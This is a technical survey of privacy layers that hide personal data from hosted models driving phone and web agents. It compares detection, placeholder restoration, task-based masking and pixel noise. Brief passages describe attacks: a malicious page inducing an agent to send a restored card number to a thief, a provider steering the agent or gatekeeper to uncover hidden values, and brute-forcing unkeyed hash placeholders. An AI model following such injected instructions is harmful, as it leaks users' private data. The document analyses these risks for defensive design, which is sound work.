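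Precision also falls when personal data is scarce, as it is on many of the screens an agent passes through, and tests on datasets packed with names and numbers don't reveal this. Suppose a screen has 100 pieces of text, and the detector catches 95% of the private ones and wrongly marks 1% of the rest. Its precision is about 86% if six pieces are private, but only about 49% if one is. On a settings page with no personal data, every mark is a false alarm.

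*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares the share of personal data that detectors find when each has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The researchers counted a false alarm when a detector marked a type of data that didn't appear anywhere in a real chatbot conversation. In their English test on card, Social Security and tax numbers, NVIDIA's version of GLiNER found 65.5% of the values and the researchers' own detector found all of them.

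The threshold can also change how detectors rank. Yuan and Li ran GLiNER with a threshold of 0.30 instead of the 0.5 in its original design, so it marked more text and probably raised more false alarms. A single threshold rarely suits all types of personal data. A false alarm on a long string of digits usually does the agent little harm, so a developer can set a low threshold for card numbers. A low threshold is riskier for names, because a detector can confuse them with the words on buttons.

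## Replace values with placeholders and restore them on the phone

Once the detector has marked a value, the scrubbing layer should replace it with something the model can use in an action and the phone can turn back into the real value. If the layer only blacks out Dana's name, the provider doesn't receive it, but the model can't produce an action that specifies whom to pay.

### What the model sees instead

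The simplest replacement is a blank opaque box. A fixed label, such as "[privacy information]", shows the model that something private is there, but it makes Dana's name, number and card look the same. The agent can often still press the right button, but it can't copy Dana's number into a message because nothing on the screen refers to that number specifically.

Realistic substitutes keep the screen looking normal. In AutoDroid, for example, Wen and colleagues replaced a name with "Alice" and put the original back before the program read the model's chosen action. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a similar program for chat assistants that replaces each real value with an invented one of the same type, so even a made-up Social Security number has the right format.

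Jathanna replaced personal data in 1,123 messages with either invented values or type labels such as [PERSON], then scored how close in meaning each version was to the original. Messages with invented values scored 94.85% and messages with labels 81.59%. A fake name resembles a real one more closely than a bracketed label does, so these scores are weak evidence about the quality of the model's answers. Jathanna also asked Claude to recover the original values from 100 messages. It recovered none of those replaced with invented values and 1.53% of those replaced with labels. That is probably only two or three values, so the difference could be chance.

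Errors are hard to notice with realistic substitutes. If the layer fails to restore PHONE_1, a payment app will reject it because it isn't a phone number, but an invented number passes the app's check and may belong to a stranger. A substitute name such as Alice may also match a real contact, so the layer has to avoid names that are already on the phone.

Substitutes can preserve approximate information, though. For questions about nearby restaurants, SurrogateShield changes the house number by 2 to 8 and keeps the street, so the answers still fit the neighborhood. Because this reveals the street to the provider, SurrogateShield replaces the whole address if the message mentions a sensitive subject such as HIV or domestic violence.

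Typed codes look artificial, but they show the model what kind of value each one replaces and which occurrences stand for the same value. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a comparison of designs for companies' text services, numbers the codes, as in PERSON_1. Zhao and colleagues add five characters after the type, as in PHONE_NUMBER#cbnhu. Their system, AbI, was the protection layer that hid most of an address but rarely all of it.

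PrivacyGuard, the layer by Yuan and Li, uses references such as ADDR#2, which points to a record on the phone. The record can hold a street, a city and an apartment as separate parts, and the model can request a single part.

| Replacement | What the model might see instead of 555-0142 | Can the agent use the number? |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | A blank area | No |
| Fixed label | "Privacy information" | No |
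| Realistic substitute | 555-0187 | Yes, but a failed restoration may go unnoticed |
| Typed code | PHONE_NUMBER#k4x9d | Yes |
| Reference to a record | PHONE#1 | Yes, and for addresses also a single part |

### One payment from start to finish

With numbered placeholders, the payment to Dana could run as follows:

1. The user types "Pay Dana Whitfield 48.20 for dinner." The layer marks the name, enters it in the mapping table and uploads "Pay NAME_1 48.20 for dinner." The amount stays readable.
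2. The model opens the payment app and returns an action that types NAME_1 into the search field.
3. The phone looks up NAME_1 and types "Dana Whitfield". The app receives the real name, as it would from the user.
4. The next screen shows Dana's name in the search field and again in the results. The layer finds the name in the table and replaces it with NAME_1 in both places.
5. The model taps the result. A tap contains only coordinates or an element number, so there is nothing to restore.
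6. The payment screen appears. The layer creates placeholders for the new values, puts them into the accessibility tree and prints them over the same values in the screenshot. It also covers Dana's photo.
7. The model types 48.20 into the amount field and taps Pay.
8. The model reports that it has paid NAME_1. The phone restores Dana's name before it shows the message to the user.

The central part of the accessibility tree in step 6 would reach the provider like this:

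```
<node class="TextView" text="NAME_1" bounds="[216,300][760,356]"/>
<node class="TextView" text="PHONE_1" bounds="[216,364][480,404]"/>
<node class="TextView" text="ADDR_1" bounds="[216,412][820,452]"/>
<node class="TextView" text="CARD_1" bounds="[48,560][620,610]"/>
```

The phone keeps the mapping table:

| Placeholder | Real value | Where the layer first saw it |
|---|---|---|
| NAME_1 | Dana Whitfield | Instruction |
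| PHONE_1 | 555-0142 | Payment screen |
| ADDR_1 | 350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B | Payment screen |
| CARD_1 | 4111 1111 1111 1111 | Payment screen |
| NAME_2 | Tom | Notification banner |

Step 4 is easy to forget. Any value the phone restores can appear on the next screen, so the layer has to hide it again before the next upload. It also has to hide these values in the record of earlier steps, which many agents send with each request. Jathanna's program keeps two versions of a conversation, one with real values for the user and one with substitutes for the provider. A program that cleans only the latest message would send the real values from earlier messages with every later request.

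The mapping table holds a session's most sensitive values in one place, so it needs its own protection. SurrogateShield encrypts it. PrivacyGuard normally keeps it only in the phone's memory and, in Yuan and Li's tests, deleted it after an hour without activity. An optional test mode writes the table to an ordinary file, so developers should leave that mode off in released apps.

### When the placeholders don't match

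The model can track a value across screens only if that value always gets the same placeholder. It can't match a name that is readable in the instruction to the same name masked on the screen, so AbI keeps words that the detector classified as harmless in the instruction readable for the whole session. This whitelist can expose other people. If the user writes "Grant Dana access to the photo album", the detector should treat "Grant" as an ordinary verb, and a contact called Grant could then stay readable on every later screen.

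The opposite mismatch occurs when the detector marks a name in the instruction but misses it on a screen. The mapping table helps because the layer can search each screen for values already in the table. Zhao and colleagues first fill the table from the instruction, then check text from the accessibility tree and OCR against it, and create a new code only if they find no match.

A value can also end up with two codes. AbI calculates the code from the exact characters, so one misread letter changes it completely. To prevent this, AbI compares each piece of OCR text with the values in the table, using the similarity score from the section on detection:

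R(s₁, s₂) = 1 − Levenshtein(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here s₁ is the stored value, s₂ is the OCR text, the Levenshtein distance is the number of character changes between them, and the bars stand for length. If R is above 0.85, AbI reuses the stored value's code.

This rule allows more errors in longer values. One wrong character in a six-character name gives 0.83, which is too low, while one in seven gives 0.86, which is enough. The rule therefore allows no errors in "Alice" but two in "Dana Whitfield", which has 14 characters.

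Long numbers have the opposite problem, because two that differ in one digit get the same code. If Dana and her brother had phone numbers that differed in one digit, the agent could ask for his and the phone would type hers.

PrivacyGuard avoids this by requiring numbers to match exactly once formatting differences are removed. But if OCR misreads a digit, this creates a new entry with the wrong number, and the phone may later type it. Where the accessibility tree contains the value, a developer should store that version and use OCR only to find where it appears in the picture.

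### Partial addresses and the ADDR#2.CITY request

Similarity scores don't help when a later screen shows only part of a value. For example, an order form might show "350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B, New York, NY", and a later screen only "5th Ave." and "Apt. 24B". A layer that matches whole strings would create three unrelated placeholders, and the model would have no sign that they refer to the same address.

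PrivacyGuard splits an address into country, province or state, city, district, road and details such as the apartment. It links a new fragment to an existing record if the two share a part and no parts conflict. Each linked fragment adds any missing parts to the record. On the screen, the road might appear as ADDR#2.ROAD and the apartment as ADDR#2.DTL.

The model can then request a part that the current screen doesn't show. If a form asks for a city, the model returns `[[ADDR#2.CITY]]` and the phone types "New York". If the record has no city, the phone leaves the request unresolved instead of typing the full address, which would put too much information in the field.

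Yuan and Li tested the linking on 7,800 versions of 240 invented addresses. They took pairs of versions of the same address and counted how often PrivacyGuard detected both and gave them the same reference. It did so for 81% of English pairs and 82% of Chinese ones. When they changed PrivacyGuard to match only complete values, the shares fell to 4% and 5%. AbI's shares were 15% in English and 0% in Chinese.

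The evaluation also included ten live WeChat tasks, each run three times per model, that required a hidden phone number, an address or part of an address. PrivacyGuard completed 17 of 30 runs with a Qwen model and 20 of 30 with a Gemini model, compared with 8 and 7 when it matched only complete values. Matching only complete values never worked in the runs that required just part of an address. The full system's most common failure, in 12 of 60 runs, was that the model never used the reference in its final answer.

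The linking rule can pick the wrong address. If a user has ordered to two apartments on 5th Avenue, "5th Ave." fits both records, and PrivacyGuard links it to the one it saw most recently. In a computer-generated test of such ambiguous addresses, it picked the wrong record in 714 of 6,000 cases. Creating a new reference whenever there was doubt would have avoided those errors but broken 1,050 correct links. In 480 simulated chat sessions, none of 4,352 links was wrong, so the risk depends on how many similar addresses a user has.

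A broken link may stop the agent, while a wrong link can send dinner to the wrong apartment without any visible error. If more than one record fits, the agent should show the user the restored address before a payment or delivery.

### When the model changes a placeholder

A language model can misspell a placeholder, leave out one of its brackets or make up a new placeholder. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, measured how often restoration works after such changes. Two local models wrote summaries and reply letters from synthetic documents with placeholders. An earlier version of Beskorovainyi's program failed to restore placeholders with a missing bracket, so the new version accepts them.

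In UK English, the program restored at least 99% of placeholders correctly across 760 answers. In Russian, the rate for names was lower, at 94.6%, mainly because Russian surnames change their endings with their role in the sentence and the program often produced the wrong form. English names rarely need more than an added 's. A phone agent that writes messages in Russian or Polish would have the same problem.

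A system that accepts damaged placeholders might match one to the wrong person. The system in *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the local table and the details stored with it are consistent. It leaves rewritten and invented placeholders unchanged. PrivacyGuard accepts extra spaces and some unusual versions of the same characters, but it rejected all 1,280 malformed strings that Yuan and Li generated to test it.

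PrivacyGuard passes rejected text on unchanged, so an agent might send Dana a message that begins "Hi NAME#7". Before typing anything, the program that carries out actions should check for leftover placeholders and, if it finds any, prompt the model again.

### Real values in the wrong place

The phone types the real value wherever the model uses its placeholder. If a malicious web page tricks the model into sending CARD_1 to someone in a chat, the provider never sees the card number, but the phone sends it to the thief. PrivacyGuard checks that a reference is valid but leaves the choice of destination to the rest of the agent. A developer could allow card numbers only in payment fields and have the agent ask the user before it first uses an address in a new app.

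A provider could also use the agent to learn about hidden values. If the model typed ADDR_1 into a maps app, the next screenshot would show Dana's neighborhood, and a text detector might remove the street names but leave a recognizable map. Yuan and Li assume that the provider studies what it receives without steering the agent to find out more, so their results don't cover such probing.

### Tasks that need the value itself

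Some tasks depend on the content of a hidden value. Zhao and colleagues distinguish using a value from understanding it. Typing Dana's number into a form is use, because the agent would take the same steps whatever the number was. If the user says "Pay Dana only if I'll have at least 100 left", the agent has to know something about the account balance, but the layer may have replaced it with AMOUNT_1.

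AbI handles such cases with a gatekeeper, a smaller language model that runs locally and can see the real values. The hosted model sends the gatekeeper a list of placeholders, an instruction and a reason. In the example, it would ask whether AMOUNT_1 is at least 148.20. The gatekeeper, Qwen3-8B in the published version, carries out the calculation only if the request passes three tests:

- The calculation has to be necessary for the user's goal.
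- The answer must not already be available from the protected screen.
- The result has to fit a short form such as "true" or "greater than", so that it doesn't return the value itself.

A series of short answers can still reveal a hidden value. A balance below 10,000 has a million possible values in cents, and each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining range, so twenty questions would be enough to find the exact amount. The gatekeeper should therefore limit the number of questions about each value as well as judging each request separately.

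The hosted model also writes the reason that the gatekeeper reads, so the gatekeeper might accept a persuasive but false reason. For amounts and dates, a few lines of ordinary code would be safer and much faster than an eight-billion-parameter model, because the code can only compare two numbers and return yes or no. It can't follow any other instruction. A local language model is more useful for vaguer questions, such as whether a message asks for a reply.

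### Guessing the value behind a code

AbI calculates its codes from the real values, and this creates a weakness that random codes don't have. Zhao and colleagues published this rule in February 2026:

P = T#Truncate(Base36(SHA256(v ‖ T)), 5)

Here v is the value, such as a phone number, and T is its type. The rule joins them into one string and applies SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards. The layer then writes the hash using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to z, and keeps the first five characters.

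The rule contains no secret, so anyone can apply it, and a recipient can look for the original value without reversing the rule. Each placeholder starts with the type of data it replaces. To find a phone number, the recipient lists all possible numbers, calculates the code for each one and keeps those that match. The revised version of the paper, from April 2026, still includes no key or other secret.

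Five characters allow 36⁵, or 60,466,176, different codes. The true value always matches its code, and if the codes are evenly spread, the expected number of false matches is the number of possible values divided by the number of codes.

| Hidden value | Possible values | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Surname from a list of 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.002 |
| Seven-digit phone number | 10 million | 0.17 |
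| Eight-digit phone number | 100 million | 1.7 |
| Ten-digit phone number | 10 billion | 165 |
| 16-digit card, first six and last four digits known | 100,000 | 0.002 |

The code for a surname on the list would almost always match only that surname. Zhao and colleagues' examples give first names and surnames separate codes, so a recipient could work out each one separately. Dana's seven-digit number, 555-0142, would be the only candidate about 85% of the time. An eight-digit number would leave two or three candidates on average.

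For a ten-digit phone number, the short code leaves about 166 possible numbers, but many of them won't be in service, and a recipient who guesses the area code has only seven digits left to find. The card row is based on a recipient who knows the issuer's opening digits and sees "ending in 1111" on a receipt. That leaves six unknown digits, and the Luhn check rules out nine in ten combinations. Without those clues, the short code would leave millions of possible cards.

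The recipient also has to guess how the app wrote the value, since "555-0142" and "5550142" have different codes. But phone numbers have only a few common formats, and trying them all takes little extra time.

*Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, a study of WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, tested how well hashes protect phone numbers when a messaging app checks which of a user's contacts have accounts. To find the number behind a hash, a password-cracking program tried every mobile number in the world in under 150 seconds.

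The codes also link users who have no other connection. AbI creates a new mapping table for each session, but a given number gets the same code in every session and on every phone that follows the rule. A provider could therefore see that two users both know the person behind PHONE_NUMBER#k4x9d without finding out who that person is.

Such codes are also a weak basis for the legal argument in *EDPS v SRB*, where the EU Court of Justice asked whether the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. A search that takes a few minutes could well count as such a means.

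The layer can easily fix this with a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret stored on the phone, so a recipient without the secret can't test guesses. Using a new secret for each session also stops the provider from linking sessions by their codes. Alternatively, the layer can pick five random characters when it first sees a value and store them in the mapping table. AbI already looks in the table before it creates a code, so this would take very little extra programming. PrivacyGuard numbers its references in sequence, so the 2 in ADDR#2 contains no information about the address.

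### What a recipient can still recover

Most of the remaining leakage comes from values that the detector missed. Zhao and colleagues asked vision models questions about the private data in PrivScreen's app screenshots. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the leakage rate fell from 97.14% on the original screenshots to 19.52% after AbI had replaced what it found. With GPT-5, it fell from 97.14% to 18.84%.

Yuan and Li repeated the experiment with newer readers and also tested a version of AbI that erased values without printing codes. The Qwen reader recovered 19.9% of the values from the erased screenshots and 21.3% from those with codes, so the codes added little exposure. They added more on the English chat screens, where exposure rose from 27.8% to 35.6%. The readers were language models that looked at pictures, and none of them ran the search for hashed values, so these figures leave out the weakness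 in AbI's codes.

A provider receives many screens in a row, so Yuan and Li also tested leakage over five consecutive turns of a session. They gave two readers the instructions and screenshots from those turns, and counted a value as leaked if a reader recovered all or part of it from any single screen or by comparing all five. PrivacyGuard leaked 21% to 22% of the values in English and 12% to 14% in Chinese. AbI leaked 33% to 35% in English and 70% to 72% in Chinese.

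The definition of a partial leak is loose enough that three correct digits in a row from a seven-digit phone number count, so a reader who recovered only "555" from Dana's number would have found a partial leak. The share of values that a provider could use is therefore probably lower than the partial leak rate. Comparing the five screens added at most 0.3 percentage points to what the readers had found on individual screens.

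In a separate test, readers identified the exact value behind a PrivacyGuard reference 1.3% to 1.6% of the time from one screenshot and 2.7% to 3.0% of the time from five turns. The references contain nothing derived from the value, so the readers had to rely on the surrounding text and on what the references reveal about type, length and repetition.

A placeholder labelled as a driver's licence shows that the user has one. A label such as HEALTH_1 would reveal that a message concerns someone's health, which may be the most sensitive thing about it. A developer can use a vaguer label where the agent doesn't need to know the type of data.

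AbI scales the placeholder text to the size of the original so that the model can estimate the length of the hidden value. PrivacyGuard adds the number of characters to some general codes, which helps the agent tell a six-digit verification code from a ten-character meeting number. Length reveals little about a phone number but can rule out most candidates for a name, especially if the provider has already narrowed them to a few people.

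NAME_1 needs to refer to the same person throughout a task, but not from one week to the next. If the layer kept the same numbering for months, the provider could follow a regular Friday payment to NAME_1. If the layer then missed the name on a single screen, that screen would identify the person in every earlier upload. Using new placeholders for each task limits the damage, though the provider can still compare amounts, dates and apps across tasks.

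In the payment example, the provider would still learn that the user paid someone 48.20 for dinner and which app handled the payment. It would also learn from the notification banner that NAME_2 has a clinic appointment on Thursday, whichever placeholder replaced Tom's name.

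## Withhold the parts of the screen the task does not need

A placeholder hides Tom's name but leaves the news of his appointment readable. The agent can pay Dana without seeing Tom's message, so a more thorough layer would leave the whole banner out of the upload. To do that, the layer has to determine whether the task needs each part of the screen, as well as whether that part is private. What the task needs depends on the instruction. If the user had asked the agent to reply to Tom, his message would be the only part of the screen it had to read.

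### A test with planted facts

Shen and colleagues designed CAPED, a layer that runs before upload, around judging which parts of the screen a task needs. They tested it on 28 tasks in apps that contained planted private facts, and published the results in June 2026. Nine tasks used invented shopping, messaging and health apps, ten used file, gallery and text-message apps that store their data on the phone, and nine used Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos.

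For each task, the researchers listed the planted facts, excluded those the task required, and gave each of the others a weight. A contact's identity or a shopping preference has a weight of 1, a private message or a sign of pregnancy 2, and a fact about health, money, legal trouble or immigration 3.

An agent then carried out the task. GPT-5.4 went through all the screenshots that the agent had uploaded, listed the private facts for which it could point to visible evidence, and matched them to the planted ones. From the matches, a script calculated the weighted seeded leakage rate ("seeded" means planted):

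WSLR = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums run over the planted facts that the task didn't need. Each fact has a weight wᵢ, and λᵢ is 1 if the fact leaked and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the payment to Dana involved three such facts, with weights in parentheses: Tom's appointment (3), a private message from someone else (2) and the name of another recent contact (1). If the screenshots revealed the appointment and the contact, the rate would be 4/6, or 0.67.

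An agent that gets stuck on the home screen leaks very little, so the researchers averaged the rate only over runs that fully completed the task.

| Protection | Tasks completed | Leakage, all apps | Invented apps | Apps with local data | Google apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw screenshots) | 24 of 28 | 0.766 | 1.000 | 0.847 | 0.433 |
| Text replacement only | 24 of 28 | 0.752 | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.402 |
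| Full CAPED | 25 of 28 | 0.268 | 0.217 | 0.254 | 0.347 |
| CAPED without checks on single elements | 21 of 28 | 0.124 | 0.204 | 0.042 | 0.102 |
| CAPED without knowledge of the task | 9 of 28 | 0.028 | No task completed | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The weights make little difference. If every fact counts equally, the rates are 0.773 for raw screenshots, 0.756 for text replacement and 0.288 for CAPED. The judge was also consistent. When the researchers had it repeat 28 of the evaluations three times, its verdict changed on one fact out of 136.

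CAPED reduced the rate much less on the Google apps, which come closest to ordinary use. The rate there fell by a fifth, from 0.433 to 0.347, compared with a fall from about 0.93 to 0.24 in the other 19 tasks. The agent completed seven of the nine Google tasks with CAPED and eight without protection. Nine tasks are too few for a firm conclusion about any one app, but results on an inbox or a photo library will probably be nearer to the Google figures, because the item that the agent needs sits among dozens of others.

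### Why text replacement changes so little

In one task, the agent looks for sunglasses in the invented shop, and the pages also recommend maternity clothes and baby products. A detector that looks for names, numbers and addresses would not replace the words "maternity clothes". Even if it did, the product pictures would still suggest that the user is expecting a child.

Gallery thumbnails can show medication, a legal form or a therapist's office without any readable text. Profile pictures reveal who the user talks to, and the icons on the home screen may show which bank or dating app the person uses. Most of the private content in a message is in the text around the name. "NAME_2 has moved the oncology appointment" is nearly as revealing as the original if the provider can guess who NAME_2 is. The user's own messages often contain no name.

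File names are even harder to withhold because the agent needs them to pick the right file. But a file called "biopsy results" discloses a medical fact to anyone who sees the list.

### How CAPED decides what to show

CAPED makes a separate decision about each element on the screen:

1. Before the agent starts, a small local model with 0.8 billion parameters turns the instruction into a short entry with an app, a subject and a type. "Send a message to Bob in WhatsApp" becomes WhatsApp, Bob, person. CAPED also replaces the names in the instruction with placeholders.
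2. At each step, CAPED looks up the app in the foreground and gives the screen one of three levels. In settings, tools and games, it shows everything by default. In galleries, maps, file lists and financial apps, it shows text and hides images. In messages, contacts, social feeds, health apps and the home screen, it hides both.
3. It divides the screenshot into text, icons and images. Very small images stay visible because they are usually buttons.
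4. If the app matches the entry for the task, CAPED checks whether the task needs any of the hidden elements. Text becomes visible if it mentions the subject or is close enough to it in meaning. For an image, a vision model has to confirm that the picture shows the subject or is a navigation button.
5. CAPED covers whatever remains hidden with a blue-gray box and an eye icon. It still replaces names in the visible text with placeholders.

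The agent can tap a covered area to request access, and the user then approves or refuses. The experiments barely tested this feature. The agent used it three times, and the software approved each request automatically.

For the payment to Dana, the entry would be "payment app, Dana Whitfield, person." Her photo would start out hidden, because CAPED hides images in financial apps. Tom's message would probably stay readable, with only his name replaced, because the level depends on the foreground app. When his banner appears, that is still the payment app, where CAPED shows text. A developer could avoid this by treating every notification banner as a private message, whatever app is open.

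The two reduced versions in the table show what the separate steps contribute. The version without the entry for the task had no basis for revealing anything on a protected screen. In the sunglasses task, it hid the shop's icon on the home screen, so the agent couldn't open the app. This version has the lowest leakage rate of all, 0.028, but that is an average over the nine tasks it completed. None of those took place in the invented apps, where raw screenshots leaked every planted fact. Of its 19 failed or partly completed runs, 10 ended before the agent reached a screen with planted facts.

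Averaging only over completed tasks was meant to prevent this sort of illusion, but it can't when the methods complete different tasks. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that every method completed, of which there are at most nine here.

The version without checks on single elements leaked less than the full system (0.124 against 0.268) but completed four fewer tasks. The checks let the agent see the product or photo it needs, but also let through some content it doesn't need.

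Much of what the full system still leaks comes from open-ended requests. "Find my latest receipt" names no person or object that CAPED could look for, so it shows a whole area of the app. The leakage rate was 0.614 for these broad tasks and 0.191 for the rest. CAPED also shows everything in apps it doesn't recognise, on the assumption that most unfamiliar screens are settings or menus. Unrecognised screens made up only 4 of 210 steps in the privacy test but 45% of the steps on AndroidWorld, where CAPED lowered the agent's success rate and slowed it down. The overall leakage rate of 0.268 therefore applies to apps for which somebody has written rules. A stricter product could hide everything in an unknown app until the user decides otherwise.

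### Masking against profiling

Cen and colleagues tried a similar filter on PriMobiBench, their benchmark of agent screenshots from invented phone owners. A local vision model with 8 billion parameters divided each screenshot into elements and judged whether each one was private and whether the agent's planned actions required it. The filter then pixelated the private elements that the actions did not require. For comparison, the researchers also tested pixelating every private element, and a cruder version that masked private areas without first separating the elements.

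They measured how much less accurately five models could then profile the phone's owner, and how much less often four agents chose the expected action.

| What the layer hides | Fall in profiling success | Fall in expected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Private areas, without separating elements | 17% to 26% | 27% to 34% |
| Every private element | 35% to 58% | 15% to 20% |
| Only private elements that the task doesn't need | 31% to 47% | 6% to 10% |

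The profiling reduction of up to 58% and the performance loss of about 8% reported in the abstract come from different versions of the layer. Hiding every private element reduced profiling by up to 58%, but the agents missed 15% to 20% of their expected actions. Hiding only the private elements the task did not need reduced profiling by 31% to 47%, with an average performance loss of about 8%.

Even the 58% applies only to the weakest reader, a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini, the strongest, got 69.5% of the owner's attributes right from the original screenshots and 47.2% after the task filter. Filtering by task can't remove much more, because agents need a lot of private information. In the benchmark, 24.8% of the private information was unnecessary for the task and 19.7% was necessary.

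The drop in the agents' scores is also hard to interpret. Actions are scored by whether they match a recorded solution, so an agent loses points for taking another correct route but loses very few for a single fatal mistake. Small losses per step can still add up. The agent UI-TARS matched 86.2% of the expected actions on original screenshots and 79.1% on filtered ones. If a task required ten matching actions in a row and the errors were independent, its chance of success would fall from about 23% to 10%. The true loss is probably smaller because real agents can often recover from a wrong tap, but measuring it would require a test with complete tasks.

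In the user study, 13 of the 16 participants rated the overall risk as high after viewing unprotected screenshots, compared with 5 after viewing filtered ones. However, the filter is far too slow for use. It took 19.7 seconds per screenshot on a powerful desktop graphics card, which would add more than eight minutes to a task with 25 screenshots.

### Sending one block at a time

*CORE* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) starts with nothing and adds parts of the screen until the hosted model has enough to act on, whereas CAPED and Cen and colleagues' filter start with the whole screen and cover parts of it. Working mainly from the accessibility tree, *CORE* groups elements that share a container, because developers usually put related items in the same one. It aims for at least three groups, or blocks, per screen. On the payment screen, the blocks might be Dana's details, the card, and the amount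 field with the Pay button.

A local model processes each block of the screen separately and proposes a next step. It is instructed not to mention the block's exact contents. The hosted model receives only these proposals, the user's request and the earlier actions, and picks or rewrites a step. The local model then ranks the blocks by how useful they are for that step, and the phone uploads the top one. If the hosted model can't decide from that block, the phone sends the next one as well.

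CORE, with GPT-4o as the hosted model and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the local one, uploaded 55.6% fewer screen elements on DroidTask, a set of 143 tasks in basic apps such as Calendar and Contacts. It completed 69.2% of the tasks, compared with 74.1% when GPT-4o received every screen in full. On the harder AndroidLab tasks, it uploaded 35.0% fewer elements, and the success rate fell from 44.9% to 37.8%.

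The 55.6% reduction covers only the steps at which CORE and the full-screen agent made the same decision on the same screen. Across everything on every screen, including screens that CORE couldn't divide, the reduction was 46.2%. A screenshot version, which covers the withheld elements with gray boxes, gave similar results to the main version.

CORE reduced the number of private elements uploaded, as labeled by another language model, by 70.5% on DroidTask and 38.8% on AndroidLab. It worked well when the task did not need the private data on the screen. When the agent created a calendar event, for example, the phone withheld the existing events. CORE did little to protect financial data on AndroidLab, where the phone still uploaded 90 of the 102 payment, password and transaction elements that the full-screen agent had sent. Many of those tasks involve an expense tracker, so the agent probably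 needed the amounts.

CORE's main weakness is that it doesn't mask anything in the blocks it uploads. It also uploads the user's request in full, so the provider would receive Dana's name before the first screen appeared. The proposals for each block can leak personal data too, because a small model given Tom's banner might well suggest opening the message about the clinic, whatever its instructions. Placeholders would help with the names and numbers in the blocks, the request and the proposals.

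Fan and colleagues also let the hosted model control how many blocks it receives. Success on DroidTask fell to 36.4% when they allowed only one block per step. But a provider that wanted to see more could have its model reject every block until the phone had sent them all. A developer could limit the number of blocks per step, or require the user's consent before the phone sends one from a messaging or banking app.

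The extra planning also takes time. When the local model ran on a desktop graphics card, a set of simple tasks took 1.5 times as long as with GPT-4o alone. When it ran on a Xiaomi 15 Pro phone, they took 4.2 times as long, about 170 seconds per task instead of 40.

### Asking the user, and learning from the answers

Sometimes only the user knows whether a piece of information may leave the device. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an add-on for agents that operate web pages. A local model with 8 billion parameters marks private information and removes it from the page before the agent receives it. In a side panel, the user can allow or deny access to each item. For financial information, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, PrivWeb pauses the agent until the user decides. For other types, such as names, addresses and health information, it only displays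 a notice and keeps the item hidden by default.

This design came from interviews with 15 people who had used such agents. They wanted control over sensitive data but didn't want to supervise every step. In a later study, 14 participants used PrivWeb for tasks such as shopping and travel. They felt their privacy was at less risk than with two simpler versions and reported no extra mental effort.

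A feeling of safety is weak evidence of protection, because the panel can list only what the local model finds. On 2,041 steps recorded from real web tasks, the model correctly identified 75.4% of the private information. It did well on health information and addresses but found only about 71% of online identities and 73% of identity numbers, two of the types for which PrivWeb is supposed to stop and ask the user. If the model misses an item, PrivWeb passes it to the agent without asking. Detection took 6.4 seconds per page. The researchers tested only web pages, and phone apps don't give an add-on page code that it could edit in the same way.

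People who are asked too many questions tend to approve everything. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns the user's answers into rules to reduce the number of questions. For each screen, a local program retrieves stored rules that fit the app, the user's role, the recipient and the intended action, then allows the upload, masks part of the screen or asks the user. A rule for a particular role, recipient and action overrides a more general one. If the program finds that a screen needs both masking and the user's consent, it asks the user.

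The researchers tested the choices on 832 reconstructed screens, with three invented users who worked in healthcare, online sales and an office. MaskClaw made the right choice 71.7% of the time, compared with 55.7% for simple pattern matching. Without its rules, the local model was right 53.3% of the time, barely better than the 52.6% it would have scored by choosing "mask" every time. The rules therefore account for nearly all of the benefit.

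MaskClaw still failed to mask about a fifth of the screens that needed it. It recognised only 38% of the situations in which it should have asked the user. A hosted model given the raw screens and the full context recognised 97% of them, but only because it asked almost every time. Its overall accuracy was 16.6%.

There is less evidence for MaskClaw's ability to learn. The researchers tested it in five designed scenarios, such as a large money transfer, using corrections they wrote themselves. A rule could be worded correctly and still make an agent act in the wrong order, for instance by asking for confirmation after the transfer. For the transfer scenario, 52.4% of the candidate rules passed a strict check of their wording, and 12.2% also passed a check of how an agent would carry them out. No real users took part, so nobody knows yet how many corrections a person would need to make, or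 whether a hasty approval would become a permanent rule.

### Altering the pixels

Another approach is to leave the screen complete and make the private parts hard for a model to read. In *DualTAP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defended against a router that forwards screenshots to the agent's model and secretly runs its own model on them to collect personal data. They trained a small program to add noise to each screenshot so that the agent's model could still use it while the router's model failed to extract the private values.

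The training relies on a third model that stands in for both. For each screenshot, the researchers had questions about private values and questions about ordinary content. The program first estimates which pixels matter more for the private questions, and it concentrates the noise there. It then adjusts the noise to minimise

α·Lₙ − β·Lₚ

Here Lₙ measures how badly the stand-in model answers the ordinary questions, and Lₚ how badly it answers the private ones. Minimising the expression keeps the ordinary answers good and makes the private answers bad. The constants α and β set the balance between these two goals, and the researchers weighted them equally. The noise can change each color value by up to half of its full range, so the noise is visible to a person.

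The test used PrivScreen, the collection of app screenshots that Yuan and Li later used to compare detectors. Across six models, the share of private values that leaked fell from an average of 96% to 32%, while accuracy on the ordinary questions fell only from 83.7% to 80.8%. The abstract gives the reduction in leakage as "by 31.6 percentage points", but the reduction was about 64 points, and the 31.6 figure is almost certainly the leakage that remained.

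Results varied greatly between models. GPT-5 still recovered 23% of the private values, and Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered 58%. The accuracy figures come from questions about single screenshots, so they are weak evidence of how well models would complete whole tasks, although the researchers showed an agent completing some tasks on a real phone. UI-TARS-7B, a model trained to operate interfaces, lost 13 points of accuracy even on the questions.

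AbI, the layer that replaces text with typed codes, worked better than DualTAP on the same screenshots. GPT-5 could read about 19% of the values after AbI and 23% after DualTAP. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could read about 19% after AbI and 33% after DualTAP.

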